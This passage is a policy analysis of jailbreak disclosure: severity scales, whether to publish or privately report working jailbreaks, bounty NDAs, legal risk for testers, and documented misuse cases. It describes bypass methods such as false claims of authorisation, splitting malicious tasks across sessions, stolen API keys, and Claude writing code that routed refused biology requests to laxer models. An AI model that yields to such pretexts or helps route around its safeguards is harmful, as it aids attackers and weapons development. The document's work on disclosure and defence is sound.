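Anthropic gives a public technique the maximum score for discoverability and can give a confidential one zero, so posting a working jailbreak raises its danger rating. This is right as a measure of present danger, since a technique that thousands of people can copy is more dangerous than one that a single researcher knows. But it can also mislead a developer into neglecting private reports. Keeping a technique private doesn't fix the weakness in the safeguards, and other people may find it too.

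Suppose 50 other people are looking for ways past the same safeguard, and each has a 2% chance per month of finding the technique independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a month is about 64%. Rating discoverability as zero would then be badly wrong, no matter how trustworthy the original finder was.

The draft's wording makes this problem worse, because two of its rules can give the same jailbreak opposite scores. Before the wording of Amazon's technique became public, the technique would have scored zero under one rule, because it was a secret that a trusted reporter had shared with the developer. But it was also so simple that another user could easily have found it by accident, which would earn the maximum score under the other rule. A grader has to choose between the two scores, and a developer would have a reason to choose zero.

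One remedy is to rate the jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if somebody had published it. The developer could use the second rating to judge how urgently to fix the flaw while it is still secret. Software security teams already make a similar distinction, using CVSS for the severity of a flaw and EPSS for the chance that someone will exploit it.

### The missing scale for biology

No scale as open as CJS exists for rating jailbreaks that give help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's abilities in biology call for further testing or stronger safeguards, but it doesn't rate the jailbreaks that get past those safeguards.

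0DIN, the company that catalogues jailbreaks, comes closest with an open score from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how dangerous the answers are, how many subjects the technique works on, and how many models and companies it affects. Anthropic's axes leave out this last factor, although a technique that works on every company's models is harder to stop. According to Thal's *JEF Framework Expansion* (2026), the system now covers chemical and biological threats, and software scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains.

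The amount of prohibited content in an answer is easier to measure than capability gain, but it is a poorer guide to danger. An answer that repeats a well-known textbook could score higher than a short answer that solves the one problem holding an attacker back, even though the first wouldn't help an attacker who already has the book.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that hacking has the more open system because of political pressure, since the government had shut down Fable 5 over hacking and not over biology. The difference also has better justifications. Security teams need to know about software flaws to repair them, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in a few weeks. Testers can check an exploit by running it on a spare computer, but checking a recipe for a biological weapon could mean making the weapon. A detailed marking scheme for biology might also show attackers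 which facts matter most.

The last of these reasons justifies keeping the marking scheme secret, but not the whole scale. Developers could publish the axes, the levels and the number of jailbreaks at each level, and share the details only with a few vetted biologists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for rules clear enough that a biosecurity expert could tell whether a jailbreak counts as severe, and name BioTIER as a standard developers could build on.

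## Publishing, reporting or withholding a working jailbreak

On 24 July 2026 Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak that supposedly worked on every leading AI model. Pliny normally publishes working prompts but kept this technique secret, citing a fear of further model bans.

No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the claim, and outsiders couldn't test a technique they hadn't seen. FAR.AI's results from the same month give some reason for doubt, because none of its 1,500 prepared attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, so another skilled person could have found one too.

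The fear of bans had some basis. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government had restricted two leading models in the previous two months, first Fable 5 and then GPT-5.6. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of government-vetted partners, and released it widely only after the White House agreed. In the week of Pliny's announcement, *Policy Pulse* reported that legislators had proposed a bipartisan bill for an AI "kill switch" after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

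Still, Fable 5 was taken off the market over a technique that Amazon had reported privately rather than published, while the White House cleared GPT-5.6 for release despite the British testers' universal jailbreaks. A jailbreaker therefore can't prevent a ban just by keeping the prompt off X, because officials may hear of it some other way, and they may or may not act.

Pliny's motive also matters to whether a jailbreak gets reported. A researcher who worries about criminals has a reason to tell the developer, who can fix the flaw, but one who worries about bans has a reason to tell nobody, because the developer might pass the report to the government. Anthropic has promised US officials that it will pass on reports of significant jailbreaks.

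### Comparing the harm

A person who has found a working jailbreak can publish it, report it privately or say nothing. One rough way to compare the first two is to estimate how much misuse each allows before the developer fixes the flaw:

cost of publishing = (misuse per day once public) × (days to a fix)

cost of private reporting = (misuse per day from independent discovery) × (days to a fix)

Publishing a working jailbreak increases daily misuse because anybody can copy the prompt, but it also embarrasses the developer into fixing the flaw faster. Reporting it privately keeps daily misuse low, since only people who find the technique themselves can use it, but the developer can take its time. Withholding it keeps daily misuse equally low, but the misuse continues until the developer finds the flaw without help.

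The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Choice | Harmful uses per day | Days to a fix | Total harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Report to a developer that acts within two months | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Report to a developer that takes a year | 0.5 | 365 | about 183 |
| Tell nobody, and the developer finds it after two years | 0.5 | 730 | 365 |

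Reporting is better than publishing if the developer acts within two months, but worse if it takes a year. The break-even point is 120 days, when misuse at 0.5 uses a day adds up to the 60 uses that publication would have caused. The choice depends heavily on how quickly the developer will respond, which an outsider usually can't know.

Experience so far doesn't settle the question. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon before announcing a fix, but its main product was switched off and officials were waiting. An ordinary report from a stranger would probably get less attention, and ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays one researcher's unconfirmed complaint of getting no reply from the company's bug-bounty inbox for 94 days.

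The assumption that developers would fix a published jailbreak in three days is also too optimistic if Pliny is right that they never fully patch them. Suppose that publication produced a partial fix that halved daily misuse after three days, and that the full fix took 60 days. Publishing would then lead to 60 harmful uses in the first three days and 570 in the next 57, for a total of 630.

The sum also leaves out other companies' models. If a technique works on four models and three developers block it within three days, attackers can move to the fourth. If that developer takes 60 days to block it, misuse could continue at 20 a day, and publishing would lead to 1,200 harmful uses. A technique that works on every leading model, as Pliny claimed this one did, is therefore among the worst to publish, but also among the most useful to report if the reporter can reach every company affected.

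Openness also helps customers, legislators and rival developers, who make better decisions when they know that a safeguard has failed. But they can get most of this benefit without the working prompt, as the UK institute's published timings show.

Finally, the comparison treats every harmful use as equal. Publishing a prompt that produces rude lyrics is fine, because all the totals amount to almost no real harm. But if a prompt produces detailed help with a chemical weapon, a single additional use could outweigh everything else in the table.

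### Reporting with a deadline

Software researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period, whichever comes first. The finder therefore doesn't have to guess how quickly the company will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional period as a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected companies privately.

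The invented numbers show why a deadline helps. Suppose a researcher gives the developer 90 days. If the developer ignores the report, private misuse leads to 45 harmful uses and publication leads to another 60, for a total of 105. That is worse than publishing at once, but much better than waiting a year. If the deadline gets the developer to fix the problem within 60 days, the total is only 30. On these figures, reporting with a deadline leads to fewer harmful uses on average than immediate publication if the chance of a fix within 60 days is above 60%.

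The threat to publish works only if the researcher is free and willing to carry it out. Someone with a biological-weapons jailbreak might reasonably refuse to publish the prompt even after a year of silence from the developer. That researcher could still announce that the developer hasn't fixed the flaw, which would put pressure on the company while giving attackers far less than the prompt would.

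Willison describes a case from August 2026 in which private reporting worked. Researchers found a flaw that exposed the hidden reasoning of several companies' models and reported it to all the companies affected. The companies acknowledged the report, the attack stopped working, and the researchers published their full findings in a paper.

### How soon somebody else will find it

Private reporting is safe only while few other people know the technique. Two researchers working separately have found similar techniques for jailbreaking leading models, so someone who discovers a jailbreak can't assume that nobody else has.

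Software flaws provide evidence with clearer dates. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) describes how researchers found flaws that let attackers run code on servers using PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Researchers at Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August 2026, and the security company Wiz sent a report 13 days later. By 18 September, OpenAI had independently reported the same root cause as an earlier finder. Some of the finders had ties, since Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme, but the overlap is still striking for flaws deep inside such widely studied code.

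AI models may be shortening the time between one person finding a bug and someone else finding it too. After one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, the chief executive of the software company Chainguard said a team there had used a leading model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris writes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

By that standard, Pliny's announcement wasn't entirely harmless. Other jailbreakers learned from it that a single technique could work on every leading model, which might encourage them to look for it. But Pliny revealed much less than Chainguard had, since knowing which program contains a flaw greatly narrows the search.

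Long delays are also worse than in the simple comparison because other people can discover the technique independently. Misuse would start near zero and grow as more people found it. If the daily rate began at zero and rose by 0.01 harmful uses each day, private reporting would allow about 18 harmful uses over 60 days and about 666 over a year. Doubling the delay would quadruple the number of harmful uses, so a developer that responds slowly to reports can lose most of the advantage of receiving them privately.

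### Where researchers can report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the available channels in August 2026 and found that they vary by company and by subject.

| Company | Channel | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks that give help with biological and similar weapons | Participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A bounty for the same subjects | Participants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
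| Anthropic | A programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no pay |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | The vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | The bounty excludes problems with the model itself |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | The company excludes jailbreaks from vulnerability reporting |

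The two weapons bounties leave out many people who might have a jailbreak to report. Such programmes often run for only a month or two and cover only particular products or kinds of attack. Somebody who finds a dangerous biology jailbreak at another time, or whose application fails, has no official way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the right teams, which most researchers can't do. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, has no guarantee that a company will act on what it finds.

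Anthropic's hacking programme is much more open. Participants can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same arrangement for biology.

Not paying for reports of hacking jailbreaks is a weakness by Anthropic's own reasoning. The company has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. It had offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in its weapons bounties. Without pay, someone considering a sale has no financial reason to report the jailbreak instead, and people who would report one for free probably needed little persuading. But money doesn't decide the matter for everyone. Gülen notes that Pliny published the gpt-oss jailbreak despite OpenAI's $500,000 challenge.

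Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers that people report them through its products. This reasoning is partly right. An engineer can often fix a software flaw by correcting one line, but closing one gap in what a model has learned to refuse may leave similar gaps open. A public programme would also attract many complaints about answers that are merely rude or wrong.

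But a slow repair makes an early report more valuable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tried Google's reporting channels and found them unsuitable. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. On the legal form, the user must explain why the content breaks the law in their country, and Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither channel lets a researcher explain a method that works on hundreds of different requests.

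SpaceXAI at least gives an address. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for making a chemical weapon that could kill many people. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but a reporter who gets no answer can't tell whether to keep waiting, warn others or go public.

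Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may deliberately not acknowledge reports because they worry about liability. They cite a warning from legal scholars that documenting a model's risks could later help people who sue the developer for negligence. As further evidence of this worry, they point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, a position the company later abandoned.

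This explanation is plausible but speculative. An ignored email is also a record, and a court might view it less favorably than a documented attempt at a fix. Understaffing would also explain the silence.

Outside graders don't yet give companies much reason to improve. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, which looked at disclosure practices among other things. Meta got D+ and SpaceXAI D−. Google earned the same grade as two companies that run jailbreak bounties, so a researcher can learn very little from the grade about where a report would be welcome.

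### The case for confidentiality

Under OpenAI's bounty terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", or non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. These terms remove the deadline that makes coordinated disclosure work. Participants have to trust the developer to act promptly, and can't tell the public if it doesn't.

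Developers have good reasons for much of this secrecy. A prompt that leaks before the fix could help somebody build a weapon. The answers a participant obtained stay dangerous even after the fix, because instructions for producing a nerve agent remain accurate once the jailbreak is blocked. A developer also can't fully verify every applicant's intentions, and a contract gives it some remedy if someone misuses what they learn.

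There is a reasonable case for even the ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks. Changing a few words can make an old prompt work again, and a method that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. FAR.AI made hundreds of working jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini by combining techniques that were mostly public already, so publishing a new technique, even a patched one, gives attackers more to combine.

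These arguments justify keeping prompts and dangerous answers secret. They are much weaker reasons to stop a participant from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to block it. Saying so would barely help an attacker, but it could embarrass the company. The arguments also don't justify stopping a participant from warning a government agency or another developer whose users face the same danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements would allow such a warning.

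The terms may also drive away the people developers most want to attract. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One said that the subject was within their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". The comments show that the contract made some interested people hesitate, but not how many capable people stayed away.

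A confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it, so terms that are too strict can lead more researchers to publish their jailbreaks instead of signing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft software, and treat the case as a warning about companies that make legal threats or break promises made in good faith.

### Legal risk for people who test without permission

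Trying to obtain forbidden answers breaks most developers' terms of use, whatever the tester's purpose. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can be serious for a researcher whose work depends on access to the model. Several other areas of law could bring more severe consequences, though how they apply to jailbreaks is often uncertain.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a computer-misuse law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A jailbreaker normally uses a valid account, so the question is whether breaking the owner's rules can make that access unauthorised. *Policy Pulse* discusses a pending appeal that raises a related question. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that uses customers' own logins to shop on Amazon against Amazon's wishes.

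Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who specialises in the Act, would treat an agent acting for an account holder as having the account holder's permission to be there, but he thinks existing case law doesn't clearly settle the question. A broad ruling for Amazon could increase the legal risk for people who test AI systems through their own accounts, especially with automated tools, though a narrow ruling about shopping accounts might not affect them.

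British researchers also face legal uncertainty. Campaigners want the Computer Misuse Act to include a defence for legitimate security research, but as of July 2026 the reform had not been scheduled in Parliament. A separate cybersecurity bill was moving forward, but it would not add the defence. Campaigners also complained that the version of the defence under discussion was too narrow because it would leave out bug-bounty hunting and writing code to demonstrate a flaw.

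US copyright law can apply to jailbreaking because it forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Supporters of independent AI testing sought one for AI research in 2024, and the next round accepted petitions, including those for security research, until 24 August 2026. An exemption would remove only the copyright risk and would not change the terms of use or computer-misuse law.

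Publishing can also create legal trouble. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on hacking iPhones because it involved trade secrets, *Policy Pulse* reports. The case wasn't about AI, but a jailbreaker who publishes a company's confidential material could face a similar claim.

Many software companies reduce these risks with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Any company can adopt standard wording from disclose.io, which publishes *Policy Pulse*. Such a promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company, and it depends on how the law defines authorised access. It also may not protect jailbreakers, because the programmes offering it often exclude jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note.

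For people outside a bounty programme, the law therefore discourages private reporting more than pseudonymous publication. A researcher who reports privately has to give the company a name or a way to reply, along with evidence of having broken its rules. Someone who posts the same jailbreak under a pseudonym gives the company less of this information but makes the jailbreak public. Developers could fix much of this without waiting for courts or legislators by extending their safe harbours to good-faith jailbreak reports, with limits on how much dangerous material a tester may collect.

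### What a better agreement would cover

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and every developer whose models the jailbreak affects. Developers would publish the rules they use to judge severity, and would accept reports about both hacking and weapons all year.

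This would restore a mild form of deadline. A researcher could threaten to announce that a serious flaw had gone unfixed for three months, but not to release the prompt. That announcement would probably embarrass most companies enough to push them to fix the flaw sooner.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a general description. If Moussouris is right about hints, an expert with an AI model could reconstruct a jailbreak just from knowing the kind of trick it used. Leaving out the method would be safer, but other developers would learn only that a problem existed. A sensible compromise would be to tell the public the subject, the severity and the time to a fix, and to share the method only with developers and vetted researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal allows somewhat more public detail. The right amount probably differs between a jailbreak for hacking and one for biological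 weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share examples of jailbreaks and ways to block them, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement to share information among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask for figures on how much the members use the agreement, since it is of little value if companies rarely share anything.

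### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would take a single report and send it to every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would check the finder's identity, have specialists judge the jailbreak's severity, and set a deadline for fixing it. Afterwards it would help the finder publish a safe account, pay them a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how quickly its developer fixed them.

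The precedent is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. It has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, coordinating fixes across several companies and then publishing warnings. Because the centre holds the report, no single company can suppress it.

In July 2026, researchers at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, took a first step towards extending this to AI by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Reporters no longer have to find the right address themselves, but developers still choose whether to respond. FLARE-AI would have given Barton-Cooper somewhere else to take his unanswered report, though SpaceXAI might still not have answered.

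Reporting software flaws to their developers has had mixed results. *Policy Pulse* describes a flaw, found by Wiz in six AI coding assistants, that could trick users into approving changes to files they hadn't meant to expose. By July 2026 Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it, and two other companies were still working on fixes. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, though it had added relevant warnings before it received Wiz's report. Jailbreaks would probably cause more such disputes, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse.

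A flaw also becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. Moussouris recounts that the PHP flaws stayed mostly confidential for ten weeks after the first report, but their reference numbers leaked the day before the planned release. Calif then posted a demonstration video by mistake, and Chainguard shipped its repaired software more than six hours early. Chainguard's chief executive said it did so because attacks were already under way, but the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called the early release a breach of the agreement.

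A clearing house for jailbreaks would face the same risk. If each organisation that received a report had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five organisations and about 55% with 40. These figures are invented, but the risk grows with each recipient, which is a reason to send the full method only to the affected developers and give governments a summary unless they need more.

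Disclosing a jailbreak is in one respect easier to coordinate than disclosing a PHP flaw, because far fewer people need to know beforehand. Thousands of companies have to install a PHP update on their own servers, so distributors need advance copies of the fix. The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards for every user at once, though this advantage doesn't extend to open-weight models.

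Government involvement wouldn't guarantee prompt action. An executive order in June 2026 required the US Treasury to set up a clearing house within 30 days to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws with the help of AI. In an opinion piece quoted by *Policy Pulse*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned that it could become something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee", gathering information and then stalling over repairs. She argued that AI already finds flaws faster than anyone can act on them, and that the delay comes in the work after discovery.

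The same could happen with jailbreaks if the organisation depended on developers for both money and cooperation. A company could pay its share, receive every report and still leave the serious ones unfixed. If repair times were published, customers or regulators could see this and act. Some legal pressure already exists for ordinary software. In September 2026 the EU began requiring manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities within fixed periods, starting at 24 hours. An Illinois law will also require yearly independent safety audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. An auditor could ask how many outside jailbreak reports a company had received and how long each had waited for an answer.

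## Whether jailbreaks have helped real attackers

Developers need to prepare for determined attackers only if such people exist, and publishing a working jailbreak prompt does harm only if somebody misuses it. By late 2026 there were enough documented incidents to check both conditions. The useful details of each incident are whether the attacker got past a safeguard, where the method came from, how much the model helped, and who noticed. Few accounts include all four. Many come from the company that made the model, and none can cover attackers who were never caught.

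### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, broke into a handful of them.

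The operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also divided the attack into technical tasks that each looked harmless. This counts as a jailbreak, though a simple one, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that the group copied it from anybody.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. But that share doesn't measure uplift, the help a model adds beyond existing tools. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools and had the resources to hire people to run them. Claude mainly added speed and the capacity to attack many targets at once. It also invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the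 operators had to check its output.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts and notified affected organisations, but the group had already extracted data from at least one technology company.

Outsiders had good reason to doubt parts of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could look for in their own records. The company also made its own estimate of Claude's share of the work, based on the pace and volume of requests. Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is easier to check because it includes such traces for several operations. Microsoft had independently described part of one of those operations in July 2026.

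### Misuse from December 2025 to August 2026

The 2026 account covers a wider range of people, from state spies to a lone activist. Several used stolen API keys, codes that let software use somebody's paid account.

| Operation | How it avoided safeguards or bans | What Claude did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | No jailbreak described | Rewrote the group's malware when security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
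| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | No jailbreak described | Searched network equipment for unknown flaws | More than a dozen possible flaws in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers | Searched for ways in and extracted data | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys | Helped develop an attack on an undocumented WordPress flaw | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
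| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Hid its purpose and split work across sessions | Wrote guidance software in place of human engineers | A guided-rocket test that apparently failed |

A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity look like the owner's. An attacker with a supply of keys can also move to the next one after a ban. This kind of theft therefore weakens account-level safeguards most, while the model's refusals and classifiers stay in place.

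The Yemen cell is the table's clearest example of people working around a safeguard. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but others got through. Within hours of the failed test, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

In the two cases where Anthropic described no jailbreak, the operators may still have used one, or their requests may have looked like ordinary security work. Either way, these operations leave little doubt that capable people persistently misuse leading models. Anthropic's wider records support this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of AI-enabled attacks. The data came from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according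 to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

But an attacker who persists at hacking may not spend long on jailbreaking. The case for strong safeguards assumes attackers who will spend many hours trying to get past them, and most of these accounts don't show how long anyone spent doing that.

### The Russian-speaking criminals

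Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks to help with hacking. Two cases from 2026 fit that description, and security companies first reported both.

The better-documented case comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (Burt, 2026) describes a man who had run a small fraud operation for five years and used a jailbroken Gemini to expand it. According to thenote.app's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*, he held more than 200 sessions with the model between 19 March and 21 April. It helped him control eight computers in a dental clinic and get into the clinic's database. It also helped him rebuild, in six minutes, the system that controlled the computers.

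Gemini evidently saved him a lot of time but may not have made him much money. Rankiteo's *Google*, an entry in a collection of security incidents, reports that investigators confirmed only one emptied cryptocurrency wallet. The fraud also began years before the jailbreak, so only its expansion counts as uplift.

The other case concerns someone calling himself Trim. The University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026) cites a report by the security company Cato that he joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026 and shared methods he claimed would bypass Claude Opus's safeguards. By July he was selling a tool that combined jailbroken models with ordinary hacking software, Aviatrix reports. He also appears to have claimed that the tool used a modified system prompt from Fable 5, a claim Cyber Security News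 advises treating with caution. Even if he had the prompt, it wouldn't have given him Fable 5's abilities.

Trim is in some ways a criminal counterpart to the public jailbreakers, because he too built a reputation by sharing techniques. These accounts show that he offered a product, but they don't identify anyone harmed by a buyer.

### What former Boko Haram members said

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models. The reports come from a single study by Antonia Juelich, published in July 2026 by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both main factions had used AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta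 AI and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives.

ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards". The methods seem to have spread through teaching. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State has offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders. Its trainers may have learned the methods from public posts or worked them out themselves.

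Sometimes the group may not have needed a jailbreak. One former member recalled that people simply asked how to build a bomb and the AI told them.

Former commanders told Juelich that dedicated teams of five to 20 people put questions to AI models and passed on the answers. ASIS International reports that the commanders credited AI with better-coordinated attacks by smaller units and with bombs that caused fewer casualties among their own fighters. These accounts rely on memories of how useful the answers seemed, and the group also had foreign trainers and years of experience with explosives. Nobody can tell how much the models added without the conversations.

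The interviewees' involvement had ended by 2024, so they were describing much older models. Today's best-guarded models would probably refuse more of their requests, but a jailbroken one could give better help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some interviewees also said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons, which is strong evidence of motive but doesn't show whether they were able to do so. Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which treats the first major cyber, chemical or biological terror attack carried out with AI as still to come.

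### Whether attackers copy public jailbreaks

The most direct evidence on attackers' methods comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) by Talos, the threat research team at the technology company Cisco. The team collected records of what attackers had typed into AI coding assistants. The attackers had exposed these records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

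IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that, most of the time, the attackers Talos studied simply claimed, "I'm allowed to do this," and the model complied. Some said they were taking part in a hacking competition, and others started a new session partway through a task. Talos found no sophisticated tricks, so these attackers did not need a prompt from Pliny's collection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Talos concluded guardrails "did not provide much protection" on any of the platforms it studied.

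That finding may not hold elsewhere. People who leave their records exposed are probably more careless than average, and more careful attackers may use better jailbreaks. A false claim of permission is more believable in a request about hacking than in one about a nerve agent. As developers tighten their hacking safeguards, simple pretexts should fail more often, which would make published jailbreaks more useful to criminals than they were in these records.

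Criminals trade jailbreaks, or at least claim to. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and discussion of alleged jailbreaks of Fable 5 within a week of its release. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial models, so its customers could benefit from a jailbreak without knowing how it worked. DW reports that extremists also share prompts and links to whole conversations on Telegram.

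An offer on a crime forum is poor evidence that a jailbreak works, because sellers there cheat their buyers. Anthropic describes a group that sold discounted access to "Claude", secretly passed the requests to a different model, and stole its customers' login details.

These accounts are evidence that attackers share jailbreaks among themselves, but none traces an attack to a prompt that a public jailbreaker had posted. Comparing the harm of publishing jailbreaks with that of reporting them privately therefore still requires guessing how often people misuse public prompts. Developers could narrow that guess by searching the records of banned accounts for well-known public prompts and publishing the number of matches. They could do this without revealing which prompts still work.

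### Attackers who avoid the best-guarded models

Many attackers may not need to jailbreak a leading model. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks, much of it written for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

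Safeguards on leading models don't affect an attacker who runs an open model privately, but someone who buys from an illicit reseller may still be using a leading model and have to get past its refusals and classifiers. Martin doesn't report how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers.

The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI still provided uplift by making the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but attackers could get that uplift without the strongest models, so better safeguards on those models would have done little to prevent it.

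This evidence also goes out of date quickly. As recently as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a record number of software repairs over the summer had not yet brought a comparable rise in attacks.

Developers' own records probably understate how many attackers avoid their models. Mishcon de Reya notes that skilled attackers may choose open models to escape monitoring, in which case they would not appear among Anthropic's banned accounts.

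### Where blocked users went

The clearest evidence that safeguards move people elsewhere comes from biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The platform's developer had already built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

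Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests straight to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse still reached it. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The classifier had worked as intended, and the users had gone to companies with weaker safeguards.

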